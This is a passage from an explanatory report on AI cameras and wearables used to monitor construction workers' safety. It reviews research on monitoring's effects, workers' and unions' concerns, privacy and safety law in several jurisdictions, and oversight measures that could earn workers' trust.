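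The one-sided records exist on construction sites and could plausibly have shifted blame onto workers, but no study appears to have shown this. A researcher could test it by comparing how often accident investigations named a worker's behaviour as the main cause before and after monitoring was installed.

### Records that follow a worker to the next site

Construction workers change sites often, so a shared record can harm them more than it would someone with a permanent job. Sitemetric's platform covers more than a million workers and over 16,000 contractors in 40 US states, and its camera system lets users search a site's history by person. If one contractor could see the alerts from another's site, it could turn a worker away before he arrived, and he might never learn why. Rogerson does not report that contractors can do this, and there is no known case of it.

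Workers' fear that records will be used against them has a precedent. In 2009, Britain's data protection regulator shut down the Consulting Association, which had secretly kept files on more than 3,000 construction workers for large contractors. Some were listed for union activity or for raising safety concerns. People compiled those files by hand, but software could automatically compile one for everyone with a badge, and a violation from an apprentice's first month could stay in it for decades.

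### What research on monitored workers has found

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 63 studies that compared people with and without electronic monitoring, or measured how much they were monitored. It expresses each result as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship.

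| Outcome | Separate samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker has about a 56% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Counterproductive behaviour includes working less than agreed, wasting the firm's resources and humiliating colleagues. Managers often monitor people to prevent this behaviour, so even a small increase is a problem for them.

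Some effects were larger than the averages. When the monitoring system gave people feedback on their work, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. By the same calculation, a worker monitored this way would have about a 65% chance of being more stressed than an unmonitored worker. The correlation with satisfaction was also more negative when monitoring came with performance targets (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without them), though the margins of error overlap. A site that shows each crew a daily helmet score and a target would combine monitoring with both feedback and targets.

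Field studies found more stress (0.16) than laboratory studies (0.00). Siegel and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies underestimate the effect because being watched for five minutes is different from being watched for years. But most of the field studies were not experiments, and firms where work is already stressful may monitor the most.

The results may not carry over well to construction. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centres. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of electronic hand hygiene monitoring in hospitals because hand hygiene is a single, well-defined behaviour, but that makes it more like wearing a helmet than anything a call centre measures. They also found too few studies to test whether monitoring does less harm when it serves the employee's own interests, as an alarm about a reversing loader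 does.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

Later findings are mixed. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice and found better performance with monitoring, partly because people felt more capable. This result might differ from earlier ones because of the country, the kind of monitoring or the measure of performance. One study of this size does not outweigh 32 samples with an average close to zero.

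#### Do watched people break more rules?

Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues surveyed more than 100 employees and found that monitored employees broke more rules. This could have been because firms monitor people they already distrust, so the researchers ran an experiment. By their own account, republished by EQ Consultants, they gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. All had an opportunity to cheat, and those who thought they were being watched were more likely to do so.

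Thiel explained the result to Brink News as a loss of agency. People usually follow rules both because they fear punishment and because they think it is right. Someone under surveillance may come to feel that his behaviour is the watcher's responsibility, and rely less on his own conscience.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, found that monitoring improved the quality of people's work only when the incentives were harsh, and made them considerably less punctual whatever the incentives. About 10% of participants stole something whether or not they were monitored. The researchers think people were retaliating against an employer who distrusted them.

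Neither experiment involved physical danger. A worker who leaves his harness unclipped out of resentment mainly endangers himself, so this kind of retaliation is probably rarer on a roof than in an office. He can retaliate at less risk to himself by withholding help that cameras don't measure, for example by not telling a supervisor about a loose scaffold board.

### Why near misses go unreported

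Cameras can discourage workers from reporting near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but did not. Suppose a scaffolder drops a spanner, which lands a metre from a labourer. Without cameras, he could report it and leave out the awkward details, but on a monitored site the manager can use the time and place in his report to find the footage. The footage shows that the spanner had no safety cord and that the labourer was inside an exclusion zone. Both men get a warning, and the next time a tool falls, neither of them reports it.

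The cameras may not make up for the lost report. A falling spanner is only a few pixels wide at a distance and is in the air for a second or two, so a camera may miss it. Suppose a site has 100 near misses a month and workers report 50 of them. Cameras that detect 30% of near misses would raise the number the firm knows about to 65, if workers still reported half of the rest. If fear of blame cut that share to 10%, the firm would know about only 37. If the share fell below about 29%, the firm would know about fewer near misses than it did before it bought the cameras.

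These figures are invented, and no one seems to have measured near-miss reporting on a construction site before and after cameras arrived. Cameras could plausibly discourage reporting, because a worker loses nothing by keeping quiet and employers already under-report injuries without cameras. A firm could check by tracking the number of reports workers make per 1,000 hours worked. A sharp drop in the month after installation would be a bad sign, even if the site's records made it look safer.

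### What construction workers and their unions say

Most American construction workers, if asked about wearables, would be judging devices they had never used. Fasoyinu, Sattineni and colleagues, in *Wearables Sensing Devices for Safety Monitoring in Construction*, cite a survey in which 2,796 of 3,011 construction respondents had no experience of wearables at work. In 2025 they interviewed 17 people who also had no such experience, on four sites in Alabama: 11 trade workers and six supervisors or managers.

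When asked where an alert could help, 13 of the 17 mentioned heat, ten mentioned moving equipment, and only four mentioned edges and heights. Ten of the 17 saw no use for alerts in idle or low-risk periods, seven did not want them during delicate work, and eight worried about too many alerts or false ones.

The study pools these counts, but some of the quotations allow a comparison between workers and managers. A concrete worker said that if the device vibrated before he felt light-headed, he would "stop for water and come back steady". A steelworker wanted a strong vibration and an arrow showing which way to step. The main contractor's superintendent thought workers would ignore extra alerts during quiet periods, and a foreman wanted warnings short enough not to break his rhythm. My loose impression from these few people is that the workers talked mostly about their own bodies and the managers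 somewhat more about the flow of work. The paper also labels its one safety manager as a worker when it quotes him.

The interviews are a poor guide to fears of surveillance, because the researchers asked about usefulness and left data sharing to future research. The setting may also have discouraged complaints, since a safety manager interpreted for seven participants and some interviews took place in the site trailer.

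Workers did raise such fears in a related trial with the contractor Rabren, according to Auburn University's *Wearable Sensing Devices for Safety Monitoring Among Construction Fieldworkers*. They tried devices on four parts of the body and preferred wristbands. They saw value in help with heat and exertion, but worried about surveillance and the use of their personal data. They raised these concerns even though the contractor's own safety director had helped choose the participants.

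Safety professionals, managers and workers have different concerns about monitoring devices. Fasoyinu and colleagues cite a survey of 952 American safety professionals, who worried about durability, reliability and the burden of information. In other surveys, managers cared most about being able to try a device first, having competent staff, and compatibility with existing technology. Workers cared most about trust, transparency and clear rules for their data. A contractor who asks only its managers might therefore fix a device's battery life but overlook the concerns about trust and data that may stop workers from wearing it.

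A British survey had more positive results. Builders Merchants News reports that 54% of construction workers trusted management to make the right choices about AI, three times as many as did not. More than a quarter took neither side. The workplace software firm SafetyCulture commissioned the survey, and workers who trust management's choices about AI in general may still not consent to being monitored by camera.

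#### Union positions

Wong Ping, who chairs the Hong Kong Construction Industry Employees General Union, supports the technology. In 2023, he welcomed the Housing Society's wristbands because workers who felt unwell could go to hospital at once, but he wanted their use to be voluntary. He said that some workers might not want the authorities to track their health data and that "it's a private matter". In May 2024, he thanked the government for promoting the technology and called Hong Kong's Smart Site Safety System beneficial to frontline workers, according to the Hong Kong Development Bureau (2024).

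Voluntary use makes more sense for some devices than for others. A worker who refuses a heart-rate band mostly takes the risk himself. If he refuses a proximity tag, a loader operator who has come to rely on the alarm may reverse into him because it didn't sound. A worker may also not feel free to refuse when the main contractor can see who has opted out and decides who is allowed on site.

North American unions have concentrated on negotiation, privacy and discipline. *In-Vehicle Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a construction newsletter from the Canadian union CLAC, reports a ruling against cameras in the trucks that carry crews to work. The arbitrator compared travel time to time in a lunchroom, where people have highly personal conversations. That comparison would also apply to the site hut where a crew eats.

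The Teamsters reform group TDU, which represents a different trade, suggests that drivers' unions demand a clause barring all discipline based on camera data. If the employer refuses, TDU's *Management is installing new cameras in our trucks* recommends asking that an eyewitness confirm what the footage shows. A full ban would ease the fear that makes workers hide near misses. It would also prevent a contractor from using footage to discipline someone who repeatedly drives a loader through a crowded walkway, and other workers might well object to that.

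Critics call software and devices that track workers *bossware*. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by Californian research and labour groups that names dozens of these products, including cameras, location trackers and wearables. Employers often use them without workers' knowledge, and some continue to collect data after working hours. A wristband that a worker wears home could do this, unlike a helmet left on site overnight.

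### When monitoring protects the worker

Some demands for more monitoring come from the workers' side. A dump truck driver died at a site in Kwai Chung, Hong Kong, when his head was crushed between his vehicle and an excavator. The next day, labour representatives called for better support for workers, the South China Morning Post reported. One of them, Siu, said that AI cameras and sensors on machines such as excavators could alert operators or stop the machine automatically. Privacy did not protect the driver. Arguments about surveillance can overlook workers like him because deaths that happen without monitoring leave no footage to discuss.

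Location data can also help after an accident. OHS Reps notes that satellite tracking lets rescuers quickly find workers in danger, and the Housing Society wanted an accurate headcount in large basement excavations. If a basement floods, rescuers need to know how many people are still inside and where each of them is, but they don't need a record of where those people were on earlier days.

Footage can also protect a worker from blame. If a foreman claims that a worker unclipped his harness for no reason, a recording may show that the foreman told him to hurry or that there was no anchor to clip to. Hofmann Law Firm, which represents injured workers, lists documentation and accountability among the benefits of AI monitoring, since the logs and video remain after an incident. The firm has its own interest in such evidence, but without a record, an injured worker may have only his own testimony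 to dispute his employer's account.

Alert logs could be even more useful than video as evidence against an employer. If a log shows 40 alerts at the same open edge in a week and no repair, the contractor can hardly say it did not know. This gives a careful contractor a strong reason to act on alerts, but a less careful one might prefer to switch them off or delete the log early.

Protecting workers in this way often requires more recording. To show who took out the guardrail, the man on the fifth floor would need the continuous recording, not just the short clip saved with the alert. That recording also shows his breaks. Pandya told VentureBeat that Everguard's customers generally want to keep data for a month or more, in case of insurance claims or accident investigations. If the firm deletes all footage after a day, it cannot misuse it later, but an injured worker may lose his evidence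 while he is still in hospital.

There appear to be no well-documented cases in which site footage cleared a construction worker of blame, or in which an AI alert alone got one dismissed, though both are easy to imagine with existing equipment. The contractor normally holds the recording, so it can find a clip that helps its case far more easily than the worker can.

### Who has the most to lose

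Unions brought or took part in all the North American camera disputes described here, on buses, in vehicles and in a factory. This probably reflects who can complain more than where monitoring does most harm. Only about 10% of American workers belong to a union, according to Steffens, who told a US House committee that new monitoring tools could also weaken workers' ability to organise. If a tag records which workers gather at lunch, a manager could guess who is organising. A worker with the same complaint as the InfraSource crews but no union to negotiate for him may never have his case heard by a judge or reported in a newspaper.

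Migrant workers may also find it harder to challenge a record. Spanish was the main language of 11 of the 17 people interviewed in Alabama, and seven of the 17 spoke through a safety manager. A Spanish-speaking labourer on such a site might have to dispute an alert through the person who sent it. A worker whose right to stay in the country depends on his employer has even more reason to accept a false accusation quietly.

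Self-employed workers paid by the job lose money whenever an alarm stops their work, even if the alarm is false. If false alarms stop a bricklayer for ten minutes twice a day, he loses 100 minutes of paid work in a five-day week. A salaried supervisor loses no pay, so the bricklayer has a stronger motive to muffle the alarm or leave the tag in his van. A manager who sees only that the tag is missing may assume he was careless.

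Agency workers may leave before anyone corrects a mistake in their records. If an appeal takes three weeks and the job lasts two, the error is still on the worker's record when he applies for the next job.

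## What does the law allow?

Whether a worker can have a mistaken alert removed from his record, during the job or after it, depends on where the site is and what the system stores. One site might use three systems. An excavator alarm sounds when somebody enters the machine's exclusion zone, and it stores no images. A camera checks for PPE and identifies each worker by comparing his face with a database. A wristband estimates fatigue from the wearer's pulse and movement.

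Privacy law barely restricts the alarm in any of the places covered below. The camera is the hardest to justify, because a badge could identify the same workers without measuring anyone's face. Whether the wristband is legal depends a good deal on the law's wording, such as whether fatigue counts as an emotion.

### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. It sets no minimum duration for processing, so software that analyses a video frame and discards it a moment later may still process personal data if the frame shows a face. The contractor can easily justify this processing, though, because no frames remain for anyone to misuse. The GDPR probably does not apply to a radar alarm that registers only that somebody is there.

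A firm needs a legal basis for using personal data, and Article 6 of the GDPR lists six. Consent is the most obvious, but it is usually the weakest at work. It is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it, and a labourer whose place on the site depends on the main contractor can rarely be sure of being able to do so. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, therefore considers consent unsuitable for most data processing at work. A contractor could instead rely on a legal obligation, but a general duty to keep people safe seldom requires a firm to install a particular camera.

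The remaining legal basis is *legitimate interests*. To rely on it, the contractor must have a real interest, such as preventing falls. The monitoring must be necessary for that interest, and the workers' own interests must not outweigh it. A worker can object to monitoring on this basis, and the contractor must then stop using the worker's data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

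Health data, and biometric data used to identify someone, need a further justification under Article 9. Ordinary video does not count as biometric data, but it does once software measures a face to identify the person. For the wristband, the contractor might rely on national safety law or a collective agreement, or have an occupational doctor handle the readings under a duty of secrecy.

Before using cameras or wristbands to monitor workers, a contractor will probably have to write a *data protection impact assessment*. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and regulators treat systematic monitoring of employees as a strong sign of such risk. The assessment describes the system, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to workers and the measures to reduce them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures,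 the contractor must consult the regulator before starting.

Under the GDPR, a firm can use monitoring data to discipline workers only if it has told them about that purpose, and it cannot reuse footage collected for safety for an incompatible purpose. Article 22 also limits decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. It would probably cover a gate that rejects a worker's badge after three alerts without anyone reviewing the clips.

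| Question under the GDPR | Zone alarm without images | Camera that names workers by face | Fatigue wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful? | Usually | Only if Article 9 allows it and a badge would not do | Only if Article 9 allows it, for instance through national safety law |
| What must the firm disclose? | That the alarm exists, and why | Purpose, legal basis, recipients and storage time, plus a copy of his data to any worker who asks | The same |
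| Can a worker object? | Yes, but there is no record to erase | Yes, if the firm relies on legitimate interests | Yes, if the firm relies on legitimate interests |
| Can the data support discipline? | There are none | Possibly, if the firm announced that purpose and a person decides | Very hard to justify |

Courts may accept footage even when an employer has broken data protection rules. In 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in the case of a foundry worker whose employer accused him of leaving before an extra shift and claiming pay for it. A clearly visible camera at the gate had recorded him. The court held that such footage could prove deliberate misconduct even if the employer had not fully complied with data protection law.

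### Which parts of the EU's AI Act apply yet

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory notes class fatigue, like pain, as a physical state rather than an emotion, and mention systems that detect tired pilots or drivers. A wristband that estimates only fatigue is therefore outside the ban. If the vendor adds a "frustration" score, the contractor would need the safety exception. The European Commission reads that exception narrowly, and its 2025 guidelines do not extend it to detecting burnout or depression at work.

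The Act also classes some AI as *high-risk*, including AI intended to monitor and evaluate how workers perform and behave. The PPE camera fits that description, and would probably be high-risk anyway because it identifies people at a distance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

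That last duty does not cover most of the people a main contractor's camera films on a building site, because the contractor does not employ them. Another part of Article 26 partly fills this gap. Any firm that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people, whoever employs them (SpringLex, 2024).

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban on emotion recognition stayed in force, and the GDPR still applies in full. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

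The excavator alarm probably falls under different rules. It fits the amended definition of a "safety component" because its purpose is to prevent harm, and it does not evaluate anyone's behaviour. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some cameras may never have to meet the high-risk rules. The Act exempts systems that were on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, and the 2026 regulation extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its first camera in November 2027 could still sell identical ones in 2030 without meeting the rules. The exemption appears to cover the firms that use a system as well as its maker, so workers on those sites might never get the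 notice described above. A vendor that retrains its detector might lose the exemption, but it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change.

### The German works council's veto

In Germany, a works council can block a camera, while an individual worker can only object to it. The employees of a firm elect the council, and under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act the employer needs its agreement before introducing technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as "capable of", so an employer cannot avoid the rule by calling the PPE camera a safety device. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides. The resulting agreement can settle who sees the clips, when the firm deletes them and whether they can support a warning.

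The alarm without images probably does not need agreement under this rule, because it gives the employer no information about any particular employee. However, the council also has a say in how the firm carries out its safety duties.

A works council represents one firm's employees, which is awkward on a site with thirty firms. In 2004, the Federal Labour Court ruled on a firm whose employees had to pass a fingerprint check at a customer's premises. It held that the firm's own works council had a right to co-decide on the check, even though the customer ran the scanner. A steel subcontractor's council could make the same argument about the main contractor's camera. But a firm needs at least five employees to have a council, and many firms that could have one don't, so the smallest crews will often have no council to make this argument.

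### Britain and the Serco order

Britain kept the GDPR's basic structure after leaving the EU. Guidance from the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts health and safety as a reason to monitor workers, as long as the monitoring is lawful and fair. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* defines a worker as anyone who carries out work on a firm's behalf, which would include many subcontracted and agency workers.

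In February 2024, the regulator issued its best-known order on workplace biometrics, telling Serco Leisure and seven community trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record attendance (ICO, 2024). The systems covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when ID cards or fobs would do, and it had presented the scans as a condition of getting paid. The ICO thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse. Serco and the trusts had three months to stop and to destroy any biometric data they were not legally obliged to keep. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, Serco had established neither a lawful basis nor the separate condition required for using biometric data.

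Preventing falls matters more than checking timesheets, but a camera can warn a worker at an open edge without identifying them. A contractor would need to identify the worker only to record who it was, and a badge might do that. According to National Law Review, the ICO expects employers to document why they rejected less intrusive methods, so the contractor would have to explain in writing why it did not use badges.

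Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Changes in force since February 2026 replaced a general prohibition, which had exceptions, with a right to challenge such decisions, as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes. A gate that rejects a badge after three missing-helmet alerts might now be lawful, provided the worker can have a person reconsider the decision. Stricter rules still apply if the system also uses face matching or health readings, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

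Workers can request the data that monitoring gathers about them, and those on unionised sites have a right to be consulted about the safety effects of new technology. But the data protection complaints process is too slow for many agency workers. Since June 2026, firms have had 30 days just to acknowledge a complaint, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Cyber Security*.

### American federal law and the Illinois exception

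FindLaw notes that no American federal law specifically addresses today's workplace surveillance technology. Two general laws still matter. On unionised sites, employers normally have to bargain before installing cameras that could lead to discipline, which is why a labour judge ruled against the pipeline installer InfraSource. Workers may not get their jobs back even if they win such a case. In 2007, the National Labor Relations Board refused to reinstate Anheuser-Busch brewery workers whom hidden cameras had caught breaking rules, although the company had installed the cameras without bargaining.

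The Americans with Disabilities Act is more relevant to the wristband. It allows employers to require medical examinations only if they are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it requires employers to keep the results confidential and separate from personnel files. A device that records pulse and temperature may well count as an examination. An employer would have a good reason to require it for work on a roof in the August heat, but not for a desk job in the site office.

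Illinois protects face data much more strongly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), a private firm that scans face geometry must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The law does little to protect a worker's freedom to refuse, because an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. The law excludes photographs and does not list pulse or body temperature, so it would not normally cover the wristband or a camera that only detects helmets.

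Illinois firms take the law seriously because people can sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A contractor that scanned 300 workers without releases could owe $300,000 if it was negligent, or $1.5 million if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The risk used to be far greater, because the state's supreme court held in 2023 that every scan could be a separate violation. Two scans a day for 200 days would have made 400 violations per worker. In 2024, legislators limited each worker to one recovery. A federal appeals court has since applied that limit to cases already in progress, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

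A safety purpose is not a defence in itself. Truck drivers sued Lytx over cab cameras that allegedly scanned their faces to detect distracted driving, and the company settled for $4.25 million, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). Lytx denied the claims, and a settlement sets no precedent, but a contractor with cameras facing its crane operators would be wise to get releases from them.

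The law exempts contractors while they work for a state agency or local government, so a face camera might need a release when a contractor is building a private tower but not a public school. According to HCAMag's *Illinois court limits BIPA exemption for government contractors using fingerprint clocks*, an Illinois court has narrowed that exemption in a case where the employer relied on having an active government contract.

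### New rules in California and Maine

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to restrict automated worker discipline because he considered it overly broad, Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. A year later he signed a revised version, SB 947, which applies from July 2027.

The signed text of SB 947 (GovBuddy, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the worker must get a written notice and, on request, a description of their data. A "no harness" alert probably counts as output from such a system, because the definition includes classifications.

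This would help a worker if the software mistook a jacket for a missing harness, since a reviewer who opened the clip should see the error. It would do less for the man on the fifth floor, who had no harness on. The reviewer can corroborate the alert with the same clip that produced it, and the clip does not show who removed the guardrail. The worker could argue that the output was "incomplete or misleading", which would bar its use, but under the law, the employer's reviewer makes that judgement first.

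SB 947 defines an employer broadly enough to include a firm that controls working conditions through somebody else, so it might cover a main contractor. It is less clear whether turning a subcontractor's worker away at the gate is a "disciplinary or termination decision". Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protections. The penalty for a violation is only $500.

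A companion law, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer emotions or collect data on nervous system activity. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an earlier version also restricted facial recognition and inferences from the way people walk, but the signed text contains neither limit, so it does not cover the PPE camera. It does cover a fatigue headband that records brain waves, but probably not a wristband that measures pulse.

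Even the headband may be legal, though, because of an ambiguous safety clause. The law "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety", according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). This could mean that employers may use the banned functions for safety, or only that safety tools without those functions remain legal. HR Dive reported only that the law permits tools that ensure safety. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. A third law signed the same day generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

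Maine requires employers to tell workers about surveillance before it begins and once a year after that, and lets workers refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones, according to the Maine State Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Bernstein Shur's *Maine enacts law to protect workers from employer surveillance* notes that the law does not apply to security or safety cameras. Employers must therefore tell workers about the wristband but perhaps not about the PPE camera, even though the camera is more likely to get someone dismissed. Littler's *Maine joins three northeastern states regulating workplace electronic monitoring* lists Connecticut, Delaware and New York as the other states in the region with such statutes.

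### When the government requires the equipment

Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance allows a contractor to collect personal data for a lawful purpose if the data are necessary and not excessive, without the kind of legal basis the GDPR requires. The contractor must tell people the purpose and get their voluntary consent before using the data for a new one. The law has no special category for health or biometric data, but the Privacy Commissioner applies the "not excessive" test to them strictly. In 2015, the commissioner found that the fashion company Queenix had collected excessive data by taking employees' fingerprints for office security and attendance. The ICO later reached a similar conclusion about Serco.

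The government requires machine and crane alerts on private sites, but an alarm that stores nothing is enough, so contractors can hardly use the requirement to justify anything more intrusive. A contractor who adds face recognition does so by choice and must defend it as necessary. Public works contracts require much more, but they cannot override the ordinance, which also binds the government as client.

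Two features of Hong Kong law help contractors. In a 2000 case about a magazine's photograph of a stranger in the street, the Court of Appeal held that a photographer does not collect personal data if he neither knows nor cares who the subject is. By that reasoning, the ordinance may not cover clips of anonymous workers until somebody tries to identify them. The ordinance also lets firms reuse data without consent to deal with "seriously improper conduct" if asking for consent would make that harder. A contractor might claim that working at an edge without a harness is such conduct.

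Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act normally requires consent to collect or use personal data, but not where another law requires the collection. Larger sites are required to have cameras, so contractors can film there without consent, but this exception does not extend to a face database that a contractor adds. An employer can also use a worker's data without consent to manage or end his employment, if it has notified him, so a subcontractor can fairly easily use footage to discipline its own workers. The main contractor owns the camera but does not employ those workers, so it may need a different exception and would have to assess the effect on workers before relying on it. The act does not apply to public agencies, so it does not govern what a public client does with the footage it receives.

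### Can an ignored alert prove negligence?

Privacy law gives firms reasons to record less, but safety law penalises them for failing to act on hazards they know about. In America, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration generally has to show that an employer knew of a dangerous condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. A supervisor's knowledge normally counts as the firm's. If a supervisor's phone shows that he opened an alert about an open edge at 10:05, the firm would struggle to deny that it knew about the hazard from then on.

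Forty such alerts in a week without a repair could support a finding of a *wilful* violation, meaning intentional disregard or plain indifference. The maximum fine is about ten times that for an ordinary serious violation. OSHA's policy for shared sites also allows it to cite the firm that controls the site, so a main contractor cannot assume that only the subcontractor will be cited.

In the English case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge held that an employer with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions. A contractor with a month of edge alerts sorted by floor knows more about that risk than most employers do. In a British prosecution, once there is evidence of a risk, the firm has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to protect people from it, including people it does not employ.

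Frequent false alarms would give the contractor a partial defence. When most alerts are false, as in the earlier 20-camera example, a supervisor who leaves one unread has missed only weak evidence of a hazard. The injured man's lawyer would reply that the contractor chose the alert threshold and kept paying for a system whose alerts its staff had stopped reading. The defence seems reasonable if the supervisor missed a single alert, but weak if the system flagged the same edge five days in a row.

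OSHA has tried not to penalize employers for looking for hazards. Under a policy it adopted in 2000, it does not routinely ask for voluntary safety audits at the start of an inspection, and it will not treat an audit as evidence of wilfulness if the employer responded to the findings in good faith. The policy predates AI monitoring, and a stream of automatic alerts may not qualify as an audit. The same approach would still suit such alerts, because it protects contractors who fix a hazard but not those who only record it.

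Switching the equipment off can be legally worse than ignoring it. Gary May, a superintendent at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2012, two years after an explosion there killed 29 miners. Among other things, he had ordered a worker to rewire a mining machine's methane monitor so that the machine could keep running.

Deleting the log is risky too, and here privacy law conflicts with the duty to preserve evidence. European regulators expect firms to delete most video within days, and to give stronger reasons the longer they keep it beyond 72 hours. In American federal courts, a firm that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant recordings. If it destroys them on purpose, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the firm. A firm can defend a short routine deletion period in both places if it suspends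 deletion as soon as someone gets hurt.

A contractor that doesn't install monitoring also takes a legal risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. If AI monitoring became as cheap and as clearly useful as a radio, a court could treat its absence the same way. An injured worker would still have to show that the system would probably have prevented the accident. On present injury evidence, that is easier to show for an automatic brake on a loader than for a camera that sends messages to a phone.

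## What oversight would give workers reason to trust the system?

A contractor could comply with every law described above and still give workers little reason to trust its cameras. A labourer cannot tell from the privacy notice at the gate whether a manager looked up his breaks last week. A firm deserves workers' trust only if they can check whether it keeps its promises and act when it does not.

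It is almost impossible for workers to check a firm's claim that it uses footage only for safety. The firm could instead promise that the system will log who opens each clip and why, and that the workers' safety representative will get the log every Friday. The representative would then notice if a manager had opened forty clips of the smoking area. If she could also block that manager's access, she could help enforce the limit on how footage is used.

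### What the EU's case studies recommend

*Smart digital systems for improving worker safety and health* (Hess, Skoczylas and colleagues, 2024) compared nine monitoring systems for EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Workers worried about productivity monitoring and misuse of their data. Users of a headband that estimates fatigue from brain activity feared "getting tired and getting fired". Users of insoles that raise an alarm when someone is down feared that firms would send one worker to do a job that usually takes two.

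EU-OSHA advises involving workers before and after installation, defining the purpose, collecting only the data that purpose needs, and keeping the data apart from systems that measure performance. Its *Principles for implementation and use* adds that workers should be more involved when the data collection is more intrusive. Some of the advice does more to win workers' trust than to make the system trustworthy. For example, EU-OSHA's *Involving workers to boost their safety and health impact* suggests recruiting enthusiastic workers as "ambassadors" for a new system. An ambassador can teach colleagues to use a wristband but cannot check what happens to the readings.

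Hess and colleagues argue that safeguards such as anonymising data may miss the underlying problem, which is that workers and employers have different interests. They want systems that let workers see what an employer does with their data, and stop any use that has no legitimate basis or goes beyond the stated purpose.

The agency's computer-vision case study is less useful on that point. EU-OSHA's *Event recognition for improved safety management* describes software from an Irish firm that connects to a workplace's existing cameras, stores data on the premises and logs events such as a pedestrian straying into a forklift route. A British retailer used the results to revise its training, and a shipping company ran safety campaigns about its cranes. The study gives no injury figures or error rates. The firm's customers run warehouses, ports and factories, where the layout changes slowly. The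 software takes four to five weeks on average to start detecting events, and by then a construction crew may have closed in the edge that the camera was meant to cover. In a table of benefits other than safety, the only one listed for workers is "preserving personal privacy", which they would also have without the cameras. Managers get "data-driven insurance" and safety staff get video evidence.

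These recommendations are sensible, but the agency has not shown that they work. Most of the information in the nine cases came from the systems' developers, and the people interviewed for the wider research were self-selected. Nobody compared workplaces that followed the advice with workplaces that did not. The case for each safeguard therefore depends mostly on how much harm it should prevent and how much it might reduce safety.

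### Watch the edge, and warn the worker first

A camera can check whether a guardrail is in place without identifying who is standing beside it. This prevents most of the harms of personal records, because the alert concerns the contractor's unprotected edge rather than the worker's conduct. Luleå University of Technology and NCC went furthest in avoiding personal monitoring by inspecting their site when nobody was working. However, software that checks only for guardrails will miss a worker without a harness at an edge that must stay open for a delivery. A contractor could start by monitoring places and machines, then monitor people only for hazards it cannot detect otherwise.

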